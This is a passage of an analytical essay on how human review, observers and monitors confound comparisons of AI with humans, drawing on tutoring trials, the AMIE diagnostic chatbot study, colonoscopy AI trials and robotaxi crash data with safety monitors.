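A second trial fixes some of these problems but has no unsupervised AI arm. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), registered in April 2026, plans for 1,200 students at ten UK schools. Eedi's *Launched*, the company's announcement, gives the number as 1,525. The registered arms are:

| Arm | Students | Who writes the messages | Does a tutor review them? |
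|---|---|---|---|
| Static content | 225 | Prepared in advance | No |
| AI with information about the current question | 375 | AI | Yes, all of them |
| AI with the student's history as well | 375 | AI | Yes, all of them |
| Human tutor | 225 | Human tutor | No |

Each student stays in one arm for the whole trial, so they no longer carry habits from one kind of tutoring to the other. The main outcome is a standardised maths test taken at the start and end, which avoids the earlier restriction to students who continued the same day.

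Tutors still rotate among the arms from day to day. If they learn from the AI's drafts, the measured difference between the AI arms and the human arm will again be too small. Comparing the AI arms with the static content avoids this problem, since no tutor works with the static group.

The trial is designed mainly to compare the two AI arms and find out whether knowing a student's history makes the AI a better tutor. Both arms have the same kind of review, so the reviewer does not confound that comparison, although tutors may correct one AI more than the other. According to the registration, the trial has a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the AI arms. By the same method, the chance of detecting that difference between one AI arm and the smaller human arm is only about 47%. Eedi expected results by September 2026 but does not seem to have published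 any by early December.

*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes a trial with a different kind of added help. Goel registered it from Harvard University, but it takes place in UK schools during the 2026-27 school year. It randomly assigns whole year groups within 28 schools either to Eedi or to their usual maths teaching. The registration lists 42 year groups in each arm, although another entry lists 24. Eedi is also preparing a separate trial in two American school districts, which it describes in *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026).

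Students in the treatment arm get an AI dialogue after a wrong answer and can ask for a live human tutor. All treatment teachers also get emails with information from the platform and teaching tips, which are "not separately randomized" according to the registration. If the treatment arm does better, the AI, the human tutors or the emails could be responsible.

The emails would probably make the AI look more effective than it is. Eedi has reason to think that teachers' use of its platform matters. It ran two earlier trials of the platform and found a clear benefit only in the one where teachers used Eedi's data in their lessons. In the other, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in the classroom at all. Eedi attributes the different results to this difference in use, although the comparison between the trials was not randomized.

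The emails could also cause crossover, because every school has both treated and control year groups and a maths teacher may teach both. If that teacher uses a tip from the emails with a control class, the measured effect of the whole package will be too small.

The combined effect is useful to a school deciding whether to adopt the package. To learn what the emails add, the researchers could have sent them to a random half of the 42 treated year groups, but that comparison would have been less precise. According to the registration, the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is between 0.17 and 0.24 standard deviations. With half as many year groups, it would be at least 0.23 to 0.34.

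### A diagnostic chatbot with supervision in every arm

Google tried another approach in a study of AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had a doctor review the work in every arm of the study. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employs all the researchers and funded the study.

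The researchers tested a version of AMIE with guardrails, here a rule against giving patients individual medical advice. It was allowed to take a medical history, but not to tell a patient what was wrong or what to do. Two groups of clinicians followed the same rule: a group of 20 primary care doctors early in their careers, and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who often work with some supervision from a doctor.

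Actors played patients in 60 invented cases and went through each case by text chat with AMIE and with a clinician from each group. AMIE or the clinician then wrote a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A more experienced doctor edited these and decided whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up. These overseers were not told who had done the interview, although they may have guessed from AMIE's much longer notes. Independent doctors rated the work before and after the edits.

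| Share of cases | AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation followed the rule against advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct (automated rating) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
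| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

Every arm had an overseer, so AMIE's lead cannot come from being the only one reviewed. Based on ratings from before and after the edits, the overseers improved the diagnosis in 4 of AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They improved it in 12 of the doctors' cases and 10 of those in the third arm. Review therefore helped the clinicians more than AMIE and probably narrowed AMIE's lead.

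Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of this pattern may be *regression towards the mean*, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They also note that the ratings may not reflect some benefits, because overseers often removed invented details or added urgent referrals, and such changes are hard to score consistently. On average, overseers saw a clinically important reason to edit 40% of the sections they reviewed, but the independent raters found no significant overall improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans.

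These results are easier to interpret than those of the tutoring trial because the overseer saw AMIE's work only after the conversation had ended, so the unedited note shows what AMIE produced without help. In the tutoring trial, each edit could change the rest of the conversation.

### Whether the same rules suited doctors and AI

Both arms had the same rules, but these may have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. Google built this version of AMIE to take a history without giving advice. A second AI component checked each reply for advice before the patient saw it and could have it rewritten up to three times. The researchers had refined that component's instructions using labelled examples. The clinicians also received instructions, but they had no training programme and nobody checked their messages before sending. The first row of the table (90.0% and 71.7%) therefore compares an AI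 that had an extra check with doctors who did not.

The task was also unfamiliar to the doctors. They normally give advice during a consultation, and medical students often learn to connect their questions to possible diagnoses as they go. Here they had to withhold advice even when the actors, following their scripts, asked what was wrong. Before the overseer had approved the plan, one doctor told a patient that she would need blood tests. The doctors also had to conduct the whole consultation by text. Vedadi and colleagues call the procedure "AI-centric", say that it probably underestimates the clinicians' abilities, and warn against treating the results as a measure of how well clinicians work in practice.

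Suppose doctors get 75% of diagnoses right when they work as usual but 60% when they may not give advice, while an AI gets 80% right either way. A trial that barred both from giving advice would find the AI ahead by 20 points, and readers could easily mistake that gap for a difference in diagnostic skill. If the doctors worked as usual, the AI would lead by 5 points.

The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors on most measures, which may be a sign that the rule handicapped the doctors. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have been more used to collecting information for somebody else to act on. They also had more years of experience on average, although experience made no significant difference within their group. These results don't prove that the rule interfered with the doctors' reasoning, which Vedadi and colleagues say further research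 would have to test.

The rule probably does not explain AMIE's whole lead. In an earlier study, AMIE also did better than primary care doctors who were free to give advice. But that study used text chat with actors too, so the format may have favoured the AI.

The study fairly tests who does better at interviewing patients by text under this rule when a doctor will review the result, but a clinic is more likely to be choosing between AMIE with an overseer and doctors who see patients in the usual way. To compare those options, researchers could add an arm in which doctors handle the same 60 cases without the rule or the overseer, ideally by speaking to the patients. They could also add an arm in which clinicians practice with the rule first, to see how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

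The comparison of doctors' time also needs such an arm. Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less time than a full text consultation, but the figure for the full consultation comes from the earlier study, so differences in the cases or doctors could account for some of the reduction.

Giving every arm a reviewer would be harder in the tutoring trial. A second tutor could approve each of the first tutor's messages, which would fill one of the missing cells. But the first tutor would have to wait for approval in the middle of a conversation, and might write more cautiously or resent the interference. The result might then reflect how people work under close supervision more than what a reviewer adds.

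An arm with LearnLM alone would be more informative. A tutor could still watch for safety but step in only if a message was harmful or mathematically wrong, without changing LearnLM's pace or tone. The 2025 drafts suggest that tutors would rarely need to step in, but the rate is uncertain because the search for errors was limited. Detecting a difference as large as that between 66.2% and 60.7% would take about 1,200 sessions in each arm, three to four times as many as the 2025 trial counted.

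## Colonoscopy trials with AI alerts, observers and sham systems

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and then slowly withdraws it, looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI systems analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Trials of these systems usually measure the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

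*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Doctors usually knew when the AI was on, so its on-screen boxes may not account for the whole 8-point difference.

### What changes besides the boxes

Doctors may withdraw the camera more slowly when the AI is on. *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement* cites research in which each extra minute, up to 13 minutes, could raise the detection rate by 6%. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK's health technology assessors, estimates that AI lengthens withdrawal by 0.1 to 0.8 minutes, depending on the system. If the 6% is a relative increase, an extra 0.8 minutes would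 raise a detection rate of 36.7% by less than 2 percentage points.

However, withdrawal time is only a rough measure of care. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that some skilled doctors find many adenomas in a short withdrawal, while weaker ones need 11 to 14 minutes. An AI system could make a doctor look more carefully without adding much time to the examination.

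A trial may also add a person who watches the screen, for example to operate the AI or note its alerts. *Nurse Participation in Colonoscopy Observation versus the Colonoscopist Alone* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) combined three randomized trials with 1,676 patients to compare colonoscopies with and without a nurse watching for polyps alongside the doctor. The detection rate was 45.7% with the nurse and 39.3% without, a gain not far below the average for AI. If only the AI arm has an extra person in the room, that person could account for much of the difference in detection between the arms.

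Doctors may also try harder because they know that someone is recording their work. In colonoscopy, this observer effect is the difference between what a doctor finds when watched and what the same doctor would find in the same patients when not watched, excluding any polyps that the observer points out.

### How much does an observer change?

The reviews of Hawthorne research that McCambridge and colleagues drew on usually found small and inconsistent effects, so they provide no standard figure for colonoscopy. Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues (2023) found a large effect in a Montreal study, *Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates*. A research assistant watched, documented and filmed the colonoscopies of 327 patients, while another 360 patients had colonoscopies with no independent observer. Doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of the observed patients and 28.3%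 of the others.

After adjustment for other differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.51 times as high with the observer (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.17). That would raise the detection rate from 28.3% without the observer to about 37%, a gain of 9 points (interval 1 to 18). The 9-point estimate is slightly larger than the average gain from AI. The observer did not significantly increase the detection of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer.

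The study was not randomized. Taghiakbari and colleagues call it a case-control study, which usually means comparing the past exposures of people with and without an outcome, but they compared observed with unobserved procedures. If the observed patients were more likely to have adenomas, doctors would have found more adenomas in that group even if the observer had no effect. The researchers used inverse probability weighting to correct for this, but it adjusts only for the differences they recorded. The unadjusted odds ratio was about 1.65, so the recorded differences seem to have inflated the raw result, and unrecorded ones may have inflated the adjusted result too.

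The study also took place at a single centre, and the assistant and the video camera were always used together. A randomized trial could assign them separately, but researchers would still need the results of the unobserved procedures, which they could get from routine pathology reports.

It is also unclear how long such an effect lasts. *Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection* (Bleijenberg, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 Dutch doctors who attended two training sessions on serrated polyps, a flat type that is easy to miss, with 100 untrained doctors chosen at random from other hospitals. Over about four years, detection of these polyps in the upper part of the bowel rose from 9.3% to 15.6% in the trained group and stayed at around 10% in the untrained group. The trained doctors may have done better partly because they knew researchers were interested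 in their results, but that effect would probably have faded, and their results kept improving. The national screening programme also audited the doctors in both groups.

Observation makes AI look better only if it helps the AI arm more. Adding 9 points in both arms leaves the difference between them unchanged, but adding 9 in the AI arm and 5 in the other increases the apparent benefit of AI by 4 points. This could happen if doctors feel the trial is mainly testing how they work with the AI, or if they worry that someone will later ask why they ignored an alert. Observation in both arms could also make AI look worse, because doctors who are already looking carefully leave fewer adenomas for the AI to find.

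### A sham AI system

An early trial by Wang and colleagues, in which everyone knew when the AI was on, found a large benefit. *Advancing Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports that the detection rate among the trial's 1,058 patients was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the next trial, CADe-DB, which used a sham system.

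In one trial, the system's output appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer told the doctor about the alerts. Patients were randomly assigned to the real system or a sham one, and neither they nor the doctors knew which was running. Doctors found adenomas in 165 of 484 patients (34.1%) with the real system and 132 of 478 (27.6%) with the sham, an odds ratio of 1.36 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

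The sham trial is good evidence that the alerts themselves help. Both arms had an observer, and doctors in both arms had the same reason to think an AI might be assisting them. The detection rate was 1.23 times as high with the real system, close to the ratio of 1.21 in the meta-analysis of 44 trials. If most of the benefit in the unblinded trials came from doctors trying harder when using AI, the sham trial should have found a much smaller ratio.

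The benefit was 8.8 points in the unblinded trial and 6.5 in the sham trial. This 2.3-point difference does not show that blinding reduced the benefit, because its confidence interval runs from about -5 to 10 points and the trials had different patients.

CADe-DB also does not show how much the observer contributed. Its sham arm had a rate of 27.6%, well above the 20.3% in the earlier trial's comparison arm. The observer's presence may have raised the rate, or the patients may have had more adenomas. A third arm with neither an AI nor an observer would have helped separate these explanations. In CADe-DB, a person also passed the alerts on to the doctor, whereas in ordinary use the doctor sees the boxes directly, which is faster but may be more distracting.

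A sham of this kind has to be believable, because doctors may work out which system is running if the real one's alerts often lead to polyps and the sham's never do. Researchers can check this by asking doctors after each procedure to guess which system was used, as Campellone and colleagues asked users of the two Woebot versions. Some correct guesses would be unavoidable, because a doctor who has just removed three polyps after alerts has good reason to think the system is real.

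### Polyp marking and speed monitoring in four groups

CADe-DB kept the extra attention equal in both arms, whereas a trial by Yao and colleagues in Wuhan varied one form of it. They randomly assigned 1,076 patients to ordinary colonoscopy, AI that marks polyps, AI that monitors how fast the doctor withdraws the camera, or both. This factorial design includes all four combinations of AI help and added monitoring, some of which were missing from the tutoring and therapy trials. The figures are adenoma detection rates.

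| | No speed monitoring | Speed monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No polyp marking | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Polyp marking | 21.3% | 30.6% |

Polyp marking added 6.5 points without speed monitoring and 6.1 points with it. Speed monitoring added 9.8 points without polyp marking and 9.3 points with it. The two effects were almost exactly additive, but with about 270 patients in each group, the interaction could be as large as 10 points in either direction.

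If the researchers had compared only the combined system with ordinary colonoscopy, they would have found a gain of 15.8 points. More than half of that gain came from software that reminded doctors to slow down, so readers who attributed it all to the AI's ability to recognise polyps would have overstated that ability's effect by a factor of about two and a half.

The averages across the table are more reliable than the single comparisons. Polyp marking added 6.3 points on average (interval 1.3 to 11.3) and speed monitoring added 9.6 (4.6 to 14.5). *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy*, a review that describes the trial, notes that the combined system did significantly better than polyp marking alone but not speed monitoring alone. The trial therefore provides only weak evidence that polyp marking would add anything at a hospital that already monitors speed.

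A doctor who gets a warning for moving too fast knows that the software is tracking the procedure, and may become more careful in ways other than slowing down. The trial had no sham monitor that displayed a speed but never gave a warning, so its results cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of knowing about the tracking.

Such software may help most when doctors are tired. The same review describes an analysis of 1,780 patients from two trials, in which the detection rate in ordinary colonoscopy fell from 13.7% to 5.7% as sessions went on. A trial with many late procedures could therefore show a larger benefit than one run mostly in the morning, even with the same software and doctors.

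### A combined system without the separate arms

A later trial tested a similar combination in only two arms. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 1,254 patients at six Chinese hospitals to ordinary colonoscopy or colonoscopy with the system. The system showed a timer, prompted doctors to slow down, re-examine parts of the bowel or clean areas that were not clear enough, and drew boxes around possible polyps. The 15 doctors knew which patients were in which arm.

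The detection rate was 32.7% with the system and 22.6% without it, a gain of 10.1 percentage points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have been more attentive under observation, and that they cannot tell what the full system adds to polyp detection alone because the trial had no detection-only arm. Comparing the full system with such an arm would show the effect of the timer and prompts. Measuring what the boxes add to the prompts would also have required an arm with prompts alone.

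In the trial, withdrawal took 0.32 minutes longer with the system. In the researchers' regression, each extra minute multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.25, so the extra time would account for only about 1.3 of the 10.1 points. The bowel was also cleaner by 0.2 points on a nine-point scale, which Liu and colleagues suspect is too little to matter clinically.

That does not mean the boxes added nearly 9 points, because the prompts could have made doctors steadier or sent them back to a fold they had missed, with little effect on the total time. In the Wuhan trial, polyp marking accounted for about 40% of the combined gain. If the same were true here, the boxes would have added about 4 points and the prompts about 6, but this is only a rough guess because the two trials had different systems and doctors.

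Liu and colleagues' main analysis adjusts for withdrawal time and cleanliness, both of which the system is meant to improve. Adjusting for such variables can cause bias, as in the earlier example of the distressed patients, but here the odds ratio barely changes, from 1.66 without the adjustment to 1.60 with it.

Doctors in the comparison arm were also under observation, because independent experts scored how clean the bowel was during procedures in both arms. Yet their detection rate of 22.6% was no higher than the 24% average at the participating hospitals in the year before the trial. Either the observer effect on these doctors was small, or something else offset it. The comparison is imperfect because the trial included only doctors with low or moderate detection rates, while the hospital average may include doctors with higher rates.

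### Trials that found no gain

Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, found almost no difference in the detection rate, which was 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without among the 497 patients analyzed. The trial took place at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, and its 14 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Everyone involved knew which patients were assigned to AI.

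The confidence interval for the difference runs from -7.8 to 9.3 points, so the trial is compatible with the average gain of 8 points in other trials. Maas and colleagues had planned for a rise from 18% to 27%, but the rate in the comparison arm was much higher than they expected, which left the trial too small to detect a more modest benefit. They did find more sessile serrated lesions, another kind of polyp that can become cancer, in the AI arm (0.30 per colonoscopy) than in the comparison arm (0.19).

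The trial's protocol may have reduced some of the other differences between the arms. The researchers told doctors to spend at least 6 minutes on withdrawal and recommended no more than 10, partly to reduce bias from being observed. The median withdrawal time was 9.2 minutes with AI and 9.0 without. If part of the gain in other trials comes from slower withdrawal, a trial with nearly equal times should find a smaller gain.

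Maas and colleagues also suggest that the observer effect faded because the trial lasted nearly two years and doctors used the AI only intermittently. This is plausible, but the trial does not test it. The researchers could check whether the AI arm's advantage was larger in the first few months than in the last, although with so few patients they could detect only a large change.

Other trials have also found no benefit. Liu and colleagues cite one at four American community centres where the rate was 35.9% with AI and 37.2% without. *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* (American Gastroenterological Association, 2026) reports no significant improvement in a trial at expert centres in patients with an inherited high risk of bowel cancer.

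Results from routine care are often disappointing. Maas and colleagues describe a study in which a centre switched the AI on for all colonoscopies, gave doctors no special instructions and saw no significant change. This would be expected if doctors in trials pay more attention to the AI because researchers are watching how they use it. But doctors in routine care may also ignore the AI's alert boxes or switch the system off, and other changes, such as in the patients, can distort comparisons between time periods.

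Skill is another possible explanation, since an expert leaves less for the AI to find, but the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found similar gains for doctors with low and moderate detection rates, and Downes and colleagues found no consistent pattern by experience across trials.

### Were all the trials unblinded?

The review by Downes and colleagues includes 43 studies of AI polyp detection and analyses each of eight commercial systems separately. In the randomized trials, the detection rate with AI was between 1.02 and 1.36 times the rate without it, depending on the system. The review rates most trials as having "some concerns" for risk of bias, "with all studies being unblinded". It also lists the observer effect as a concern, citing the Montreal study.

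That description does not fit CADe-DB, a polyp detection trial that the review cites and that has "double-blind" in its title. The reviewers may have counted it as unblinded because the observer saw the system's output, or they may have been summarising the trials loosely. The doctors and patients in CADe-DB, whose expectations matter most for this outcome, did not know the assignments.

The statement is accurate for the other trials described here, including the four-group trial, where doctors would almost certainly have noticed whether speed warnings appeared. So the review's concern about the observer effect applies to most of the evidence. The sham trial makes it unlikely that observation explains the whole benefit, but it is one trial of one system, and its result only just excludes no effect.

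### What happens when the AI is removed

In most of these trials, the same doctors examine patients in both arms, so what they learn from the AI can affect their exams in the comparison arm, as with the LearnLM tutors. They may also come to rely on the AI and look less carefully without it, which would lower the comparison arm's results and exaggerate the AI's benefit. For example, suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 30% to 35%, but working with it lowers their unaided rate to 27%. The trial would show a gain of 8 points, though the gain over the doctor's original rate is only 5.

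*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI has lasting effects on doctors. The study followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The outcome was the share of patients with at least one polyp that the doctor judged by eye to be 5 millimetres or larger.

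| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients, their odds of finding such a polyp were 1.43 times as high with the AI as before it (interval 1.11 to 1.84). After the AI was gone, the odds were about the same as before it (ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). This second ratio accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy, but not for differences between patients. The group's raw rate was still 4.4 points higher in the last phase than in the first, mainly because the three doctors with the lowest first-phase rates did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, compared with 299 of 678 in the first. If every doctor had kept their first-phase rate, the new mix of doctors would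 have raised the group's rate to about 36%.

The results rule out a very large lasting change but not a moderate one. For the less experienced doctors, the interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 7. Their patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors in the study found polyps more often in older patients and those without the disease, so these differences could have raised the later rate. The study had no group of doctors who never used the AI. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of colonoscopy experience, and this ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI.

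Pedersen and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which experienced doctors became worse at colonoscopy without AI. The doctors in that study were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

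The earlier study is more relevant to trials because a doctor who examines one patient with AI and the next without it is in the same position as the doctors Budzyń and colleagues studied. Even if any loss of skill disappears within weeks of removing the AI, it could lower the comparison arm's results throughout a trial. However, the evidence on alternating use is mixed. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, although they caution that growing experience may have affected that result.

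Researchers can look for this problem by comparing each doctor's results in the comparison arm with that doctor's results before the trial. Liu and colleagues could do this because they recorded 100 earlier colonoscopies for each doctor. But a fall in unaided skill could cancel out a rise in detection from being observed, leaving a rate that looks normal. A stronger design would randomly assign some doctors never to use the AI during the trial and observe them in the same way as the others. The difference between their results and the unaided results of the doctors who alternate would measure how much using the AI had changed the comparison arm. This design would need many more than 13 doctors because individual detection rates vary widely, from 12% to 46% in the first phase of the Norwegian study.

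## Robotaxis with a safety monitor on board

A *robotaxi* is a taxi driven by software. Companies often start a service with a *safety monitor* in each car, an employee who watches the road and can stop the car or take over, and remove the monitor later. Nobody randomly assigns miles to monitored cars, driverless cars and human drivers, so the three groups also differ in their streets, speeds and hours. Even if analysts could adjust for these differences, the monitored cars' crash rate would still reflect the monitor's efforts to prevent crashes as well as the software's driving.

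Suppose one company's software would crash 20 times in a million miles without monitors, and monitors prevent 15 of those crashes, so the public record shows only 5. A rival's software crashes 8 times in a million miles with no monitor, so it looks worse even though it is much safer. This is another example of the repair route, but a prevented crash usually leaves no public trace, whereas a corrected exam answer can be stored next to the original. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* describes Tesla's monitors as preventing "an unknown number of crashes".

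A monitor can also cause a crash, for example by braking unnecessarily in front of a car that is following closely or by grabbing the wheel too late. The clearest examples so far involve employees who drive Tesla's cars remotely. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two such crashes in Austin, Texas, both with a monitor on board. In July 2025 a remote operator sped up and drove over a curb into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

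Crash data rarely separate such errors from the software's. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), count a crash as the automation's even if a supervisor took over at the last moment to avoid it. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise keep crashes off its record by having monitors take the wheel just before impact. But it also attributes the crash to the software when a monitor's swerve makes things worse.

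### Who was in the cars in 2025 and 2026

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a monitor in each, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitors sat in the passenger seat. Jacobs explains in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had human drivers.

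Tesla gave its first Austin rides without a monitor in January 2026, but it removed monitors slowly. In March, Electrek (2026) used data from independent trackers to count about 35 cars with monitors and one without, which stayed within a small part of the service area. Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in July. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that the total passed a million about six weeks later. By 18 October it was 3.1 million, with over two thirds of those miles in Austin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Tesla excluded the Bay Area from that total because its cars there still have a driver at the wheel.

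Waymo carries paying passengers mostly without a driver, but it also tests cars with supervisors. It publishes only its "rider-only" mileage, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Companies must report crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. They do not have to report their mileage or how much of it a human supervised, as Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) points out.

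The table lists the crash counts that are reported with a mileage figure, and one that is not. The 95% Poisson intervals are calculated from the counts. They reflect only random variation in the counts and treat the mileage as exact.

| Fleet | Human in the car | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, June 2025 to January 2026 | Monitor | About 0.8 million (estimate) | 14 reported | 17.5 (9.6 to 29) |
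| Tesla, late January to September 2026 | None | Nearly 2 million | 24 reported | 12 (7.7 to 18) |
| Waymo, July 2021 to December 2024 | Supervisor | Not published | 25 police-reportable | Unknown |
| Waymo, July 2021 to December 2024 | None | About 50 million | 64 police-reportable | 1.28 (0.99 to 1.6) |
| Human drivers, same areas as Waymo | Driver | About 222 billion | Police-reported | 4.06 |

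The first mileage figure is weak. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) describes it as paid miles. If that excludes trips without passengers, the crash rate is too high, because some of the crashes happened in empty cars. The driverless Tesla figures come from Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that uses NHTSA's files. The Waymo counts come from Carrier Management (2026), and the last two rates come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

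Tesla's crash rate was about a third lower after the monitors left, with an interval from roughly a 65% fall to a 33% rise. This does not show that the monitors caused crashes, because the interval includes no change, the software also changed over the period, and Tesla chose where to send the first driverless cars. To measure the monitors' effect, Tesla would have to assign them to cars at random and run all the cars with the same software on the same streets. If monitors halved a rate of 12 crashes per million miles, each group would need about 4 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

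### Comparisons that mix different miles and different crashes

Several published comparisons set Teslas with safety monitors against driverless Waymos. Fortune (2026) compared Tesla's early Austin record with Waymo's 127 million miles. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* made a similar comparison, and listed all 1,267 crashes that Waymo had reported beside its driverless mileage alone. Waymo's crash reports include supervised cars, so a rate calculated from those figures counts the supervised cars' crashes but not their miles.

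In the IIHS data, Waymo had 89 police-reportable crashes, 25 of them supervised. Teoh and colleagues left out those 25 and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. If they had divided all 89 crashes by Waymo's driverless miles, the rate would have been 1.78 per million miles, or 56% below human drivers.

Even the label "driverless" can be unreliable. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* lists four crashes of Tesla's new two-seater as driverless. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, written partly with AI, lists the same four but describes one of the cars as having a monitor on board.

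The result also depends on the choice of human benchmark. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares one Tesla robotaxi crash per 57,000 miles with Tesla's own figure for its drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and with a figure it attributes to NHTSA, one crash per 500,000 miles. The monitored robotaxis crash four times as often as people on the first benchmark and nearly nine times as often on the second.

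Both ratios probably exaggerate, since robotaxi companies report bumps that few people would report to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the narratives of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would count, and the resulting rate of 3.9 per million miles would be close to the human rate of 4.06. But the 22% comes from older reports. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold on 16 June 2025, days before Tesla's launch, so a larger share of Tesla's crashes may be serious enough to count. On the other hand, UA.News gives a median speed of only 1 mph just before the crash in 43 Tesla reports, and a maximum of 29 mph. The monitored Teslas may have crashed about as often as human drivers or several times as often. Either way, their crash rate with monitors doesn't establish what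 it would have been without them.

### Replaying takeovers in Waymo's 2020 report

Companies can estimate the missing crashes because their cars record what happened before each takeover. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat. The results are now history, since they describe 2019 software on suburban roads with limits of up to 45 mph, but the method remains useful. It is called *counterfactual simulation*, and it has five steps:

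1. Take the car's position, speed, acceleration and sensor data from the moment before the operator took over.
2. Run the software version that was in the car that day, and simulate what it would have done over the next few seconds.
3. Check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
4. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved to avoid a collision.
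5. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The fourth step is necessary because other people react to the car. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps going. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the robotaxi slows down and the recorded car behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

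Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, and simulation added 27 that operators had prevented, for a total of 47. Two of the actual contacts would have been worse without the operator, so the report lists them under their simulated outcomes, giving 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
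| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| All others | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

One of the actual contacts happened in a further 65,000 miles with no operator. That leaves 19 actual contacts in the supervised miles, or 3.1 per million miles. Adding the 27 prevented contacts gives 7.5 per million (interval 5.5 to 10), so the supervised record understated the estimated rate without an operator by a factor of 2.4. The driverless miles were far too few to check this estimate, since one contact in 65,000 miles is compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 86 per million.

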